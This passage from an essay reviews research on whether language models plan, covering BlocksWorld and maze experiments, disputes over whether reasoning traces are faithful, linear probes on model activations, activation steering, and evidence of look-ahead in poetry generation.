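GPT-4's score rose from 3.8% to 59.3%, but only with a prompt written for one narrow type of problem, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single tower. Prompts that taught a general method for BlocksWorld helped far less. The gains from the narrow prompt also shrank quickly when the towers were taller than those in the examples.

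Someone who understands how to build a tower of three blocks can build one of ten, but GPT-4 seems to have copied the form of the examples. However, taller towers also give a model more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy would fall somewhat even if it had learned the method. The result is strong evidence that GPT-4 gained little from demonstrations, but much weaker evidence about reasoning models, which do not rely on them.

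### Do the written steps mean what they say?

With reasoning models, the dispute shifted to the text they write before answering. If that text records a search, it is direct evidence that the models look ahead. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using mazes, where a program can check every written step.

They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 squares. Each training example included a correct path and a trace of how the search method A\* found it. A\* always continues from the candidate square with the lowest value of *g* + *h*, where *g* is the number of steps taken to reach the square and *h* is its horizontal plus vertical distance from the goal. The trace lists each square the search adds to its candidates and each one it finishes with. A validator can replay the trace and find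 any step that A\* would not allow.

Some models learned from paths alone, some from paths with the correct traces, and some from paths with traces of different mazes.

| What the training data contained | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Share of those with a valid trace | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no trace | 0.1% |
| Paths and their own traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
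| Paths and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

Writing a trace helped greatly, even when the trace was unrelated to the maze. In a smaller experiment, models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect traces did worse than models trained on only one kind. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern matters more than correct content.

Further training with reinforcement learning rewarded only correct paths. In models trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, it raised the share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But in the models from the table, the share of valid traces stayed at about 97% or 98% on their usual kind of maze.

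This experiment shows that a trace can help without making sense, but not that models ignore traces that do make sense. Models with the right traces may have used them, while those with the wrong ones benefited from the extra computation in some other way. To find out, researchers could change a step partway through a trace and see whether the path changes too.

The standard for a valid trace is also strict, since one wrong step among thousands of tokens makes it invalid. On mazes that needed longer traces than any in training, only 51.8% of the correct paths came with a valid trace. A small error rate per step could produce much of that decline.

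Valmeekam and colleagues also examined whether harder mazes led to longer traces. The rank correlation between trace length and difficulty was 0.98 on the kind of maze the model had trained on, but 0.02 on an unfamiliar kind. In a related test, a model wrote extremely long traces for grids with no walls. Longer reasoning can therefore look like a response to a harder problem when it only reflects the training data.

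Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) set out the group's wider case in a position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They accept that the extra tokens improve answers but object to treating them as a record of how the model reached its answer. They report an experiment in which people who could not check the answers themselves saw an answer either alone or with its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them more likely to accept the answer, even when it was wrong. The paper advises checking the solution and placing no trust in the text that precedes it.

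Other studies find gaps between a model's written reasoning and its answer. *SafeInferCom*, an October 2026 paper on robot planning, reports that a model can find a valid plan in its reasoning but not give it as the final answer, or give a valid final plan that appears nowhere in its reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to counting problems. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning could not have produced the number the model gave. Sometimes the reasoning stopped early, and sometimes the model accepted a number that had appeared before any counting began.

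*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position. The tokens are part of the process that produces the answer, and they can sometimes be read as logical steps, but they do not faithfully explain the computation. On this view, they work like notes. A line such as "C is now on the table" can help a model choose a legal next move, even if the text doesn't show why the model moved C.

In BlocksWorld, notes about where the blocks are would be evidence that the model tracks the state, but they would not show that it had compared several possible futures before choosing a move.

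### Kambhampati's position in 2026

Kambhampati used to focus on what models fail to do, but in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, July 2026) he accepts that reasoning models can work and calls these "wondrous times". He disputes the usual explanation of why they work. He still describes the process as approximate retrieval, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his account, the written steps make the right continuation more likely, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory.

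The position paper expresses this idea as a formula. If *T* is the task and *A* is some added text, the model has to learn to write an *A* for which

P(correct answer given *T* and *A*) > P(correct answer given *T* alone).

In the formula, *A* is useful if it raises the probability of a correct answer. A sound derivation would do that, but text that makes no sense to a reader could too, so the formula doesn't show which kind a model writes.

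Kambhampati also speaks of an "inference horizon", the number of steps a model can follow reliably after training. He thinks that Apple's study "The Illusion of Thinking" exposed this limit, and that newer models have extended it, usually without learning the underlying algorithm.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects that reading. He told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He added that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so his claim still needs a published test. He also said that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would, and pointed to the chain of thought released with its solution to a famous mathematical problem. But OpenAI released a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, which is poor evidence of how the model reasons.

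"Approximate retrieval" is hard to test. In its narrow sense, the idea predicts failure on problems with no close relative in the training data. The results of Corrêa and colleagues count against that version: with the names disguised, the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell no more in the kinds of problem it didn't recognise than in those it did. If retrieval also includes combining small, familiar steps into a long, new solution, it can explain almost any success, but then it differs little from what many people would call reasoning.

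### The case that models now plan

Corrêa and colleagues write that the question of whether language models can plan "is settling", and that researchers should ask what to build with models that can. Their evidence supports this for the first of the three claims, because the tasks were new, a validator checked the plans, and the best model solved about as many tasks as the best planner. They are more cautious about how the model plans, and say that understanding this might help explain planning itself.

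Bohnet and colleagues offer two explanations for Gemini 3 Pro's long, optimal BlocksWorld plans. In the first, *algorithmic simulation*, the model works through the problem step by step in its reasoning text, which it uses as working memory. In the second, *geometric navigation*, it forms an internal map in which blocks from the same tower lie close together, so it can find the right tower without searching the list of facts. They favour the first because the amount of reasoning grew with the length of the plan, and because summaries of the reasoning show the model following the towers block by block.

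The summaries are weaker evidence than the token counts because Google condenses the model's full text before showing it to users, and steps that look orderly in a summary may have been less orderly in the original. The token counts avoid this problem, but BlocksWorld is one of the most familiar planning problems, and the maze experiment shows that length can follow difficulty on familiar problems and lose all connection with it on unfamiliar ones.

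Bohnet and colleagues add the internal map because step-by-step simulation does not seem to explain how the model finds the block above b34 in a long, shuffled list without going through all of it. This may need less explanation than they suggest. Language models of this type compare each new token with everything in the prompt at once, so they can look up a single fact without writing out a search. The research that suggested such maps also found them only for graphs that a model had learned in training, not for graphs that it read in a prompt.

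In a footnote, they distinguish simulation, where a model keeps track of which facts are true after each action, from *scripting*, where it produces a fixed sequence such as "unstack everything". They think Gemini is closer to simulation because it recognises when a covered block becomes free, but they can't rule out a repeated pattern. That caution is sensible, because removing blocks from the top down always frees the next one, whether or not the model keeps track of it.

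The two explanations predict different results when the usual script is wasteful. Gemini's plans for Interleaved Harvest are mostly too long, which suggests that it follows a script, with occasional exceptions.

### Would we say that a person was planning?

If someone solves every BlocksWorld problem with the standard method of unstacking all the blocks and then rebuilding, we would say they have a plan. Whether we would also say they are planning depends on where they got the method.

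Someone who has never seen the puzzle and works out from the rules that a method always succeeds has done something harder than solving one problem. Planning researchers call this *generalised planning*, which means finding a single method that solves every problem of a kind. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to write programs for whole classes of problem. Someone who follows a method they read in a book still has to keep track of the blocks, but they don't have to work out the method or consider alternatives.

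Many people can solve a Rubik's Cube with memorised sequences. We accept that they can solve it, but we don't assume that they look 50 turns ahead or conclude that they can't plan, because we learn little about their planning from watching them solve a cube.

The same standard should apply to a model. The recipe is a legitimate way to produce valid plans, so using it fully supports the first claim. It only partly supports the second, because the recipe requires keeping track of the current state but not comparing possible futures.

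A fairer test would be one where the standard recipe doesn't work. The Apple study's blocks puzzle did this by limiting the table to three stacks, and the reasoning models of early 2025 failed on its larger versions. A person who knew only the standard recipe would also get stuck, but one who could plan would at least be able to look for another method.

### What researchers find inside the models

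Written reasoning and final plans are both outputs. Researchers can also examine the activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that tries to read one fact from those numbers. If **h** is the list of activations, the probe calculates

P(the fact is true) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*),

where σ turns any number into a probability, and **w** and *b* are values that researchers fit to examples. They then test the probe on examples that they left out.

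In June 2026, Emami, Qiang and Graf used probes on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They trained copies of the model to write plans for BlocksWorld problems with three to five blocks and for a simple delivery problem. The training data contained only legal actions. After training, the copies that directly wrote plans solved about 99% of new problems of the same size.

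The researchers stopped each finished plan at a random step and listed every possible next action, legal or not. They added each action in turn to the partial plan and recorded the model's activations. Probes on the middle and later layers could distinguish legal from illegal actions almost perfectly. Often more than 90% of the listed actions were illegal, but the researchers used a measure that gives no credit for always answering "illegal".

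The results for the state itself were uneven. A probe could detect perfectly whether the arm was empty, but probes for whether one particular block was on another did badly. This counts against the idea of an internal map, since those relations define the towers. Emami and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from the data, because any given block is rarely on any other given block, so a probe has few positive examples to learn from. It is also possible that the model checks a relation when an action depends on it and never stores a complete representation of the towers.

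They also compared three kinds of training data: short random sequences of legal actions, random sequences that never return to an earlier state, and efficient plans from a conventional planner. As another measure of what the model had learned, they checked whether it gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one.

| Training data | Legal actions all ranked above illegal ones | Goal reached, 3–5 blocks | Goal reached, 6 blocks | All actions legal, 6 blocks |
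|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 80% | 97% | 0% | 72% |
| Random, no repeated states | 36% | 99% | 53% | 53% |
| Planner's plans | 9% | 100% | 59% | 64% |

The broader training data made the model much better at recognizing legal actions, at least by this measure, but not at planning. With six blocks, the model trained on random sequences usually made only legal moves but never reached the goal. The model trained on a planner's efficient plans ranked legal actions badly but solved more than half of the problems, though its results varied widely between training runs.

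The training data partly explains these results. The random sequences were only two to five actions long, so they offered no practice with long plans. A model that has seen only efficient plans also has no reason to give a high probability to a legal but useless move. Even so, the results show that a model can represent the rules of BlocksWorld well and still fail to look ahead, whereas the second claim combines these two abilities.

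The probes for legal actions still worked well on problems with six to ten blocks, even in the model that reached no goals. That model encoded which actions were legal, but Emami and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it used this information.

### Reading a signal and changing it

A probe can show that a model's activations contain certain information in a form that is easy to extract, but not that the model relies on it. The information might be a by-product, like the heat of a car engine, which shows that the car has been running but doesn't move the wheels. If a probe fails, the information may still be present but encoded in a way that a simple formula can't extract.

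Researchers can go further by changing the activations and observing the effect. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues did this in October in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), using ChainSearch, their version of the number puzzle Countdown. They trained a tiny 3-million-parameter model on more than a million solutions that show the whole search, including a special token for going back to an earlier state.

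Early in the search, probes could predict better than chance whether the model's final answer would be right. By the end, they scored a randomly chosen successful attempt higher than a randomly chosen failed one about 94% of the time. The early signal is more interesting, since by the end the model has written most of its answer.

The researchers then added a multiple of the "correctness" direction to the activations while the model worked, to see whether this would improve its answers. They built the direction in three ways and tried many settings. In one typical comparison on 256 problems, the change corrected five wrong answers but made four right answers wrong. In another, it corrected three and made seven wrong. No setting helped consistently, even when the researchers optimised the direction to make correct answers more likely.

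So a signal that lets an observer judge whether the search is going well may not control the search. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the model may still use the information in a more complicated form than a single direction can capture. A model with 3 million parameters may also work differently from one thousands of times larger.

Their second kind of probe predicts whether a state can still lead to the target, but their example of a dead end is wrong. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, they say the target is out of reach after 6 × 75 = 450, but 450 − (3 × 10 − 50 ÷ 10) = 425. If this is only a badly chosen example, it doesn't affect the results. If the program that labelled the states made similar mistakes, the results for that probe would be less reliable, but the results for final answers would stand.

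The best-known evidence that a language model looks ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activations already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted the representation of an unrelated word, the model often wrote a line that led naturally to that word.

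This is stronger evidence than a probe result alone, because changing the representation changed the whole line. The model had chosen a later word and written towards it, which is looking ahead in an ordinary sense. But a line of verse is short and most words that fit the grammar are allowed, whereas in BlocksWorld a model has to work out what every action does to the blocks and which actions that makes possible. The poetry result shows that a model that predicts the next word can still choose a later one in advance, but it doesn't show that Gemini finds a plan of 500 actions in the same way.

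### Which disagreements are about facts?

Little factual disagreement remains about the first claim for standard planning problems. The best models produce valid plans for many new problems but still fail on others that a planning program solves. How well their success extends to problems with unfamiliar rules is an open factual question.

The second claim involves the most important factual disputes. One is whether a model's written steps cause it to choose one plan over another or mainly give it more room to compute. Another is whether the model compares possible futures or follows a learned procedure, and the answer may differ between BlocksWorld and Sokoban, or between two models. These questions have answers, even though outsiders can't yet examine the full reasoning text or activations of the leading closed models.

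The third claim involves almost no factual dispute, since both sides agree that a model alone offers no guarantee. They can still disagree about whether a process must offer a guarantee to count as planning. If it must, only certain programs plan, and people don't.

Some of the remaining disagreement is also about words. Two researchers could agree on every step Gemini takes when it clears a tower, yet one could call it planning and the other following a recipe. They could also agree that a model built a new solution from familiar pieces but disagree about whether to call that reasoning or retrieval. No further experiment would settle these disputes, but the researchers could avoid them by saying which of the three claims they mean.
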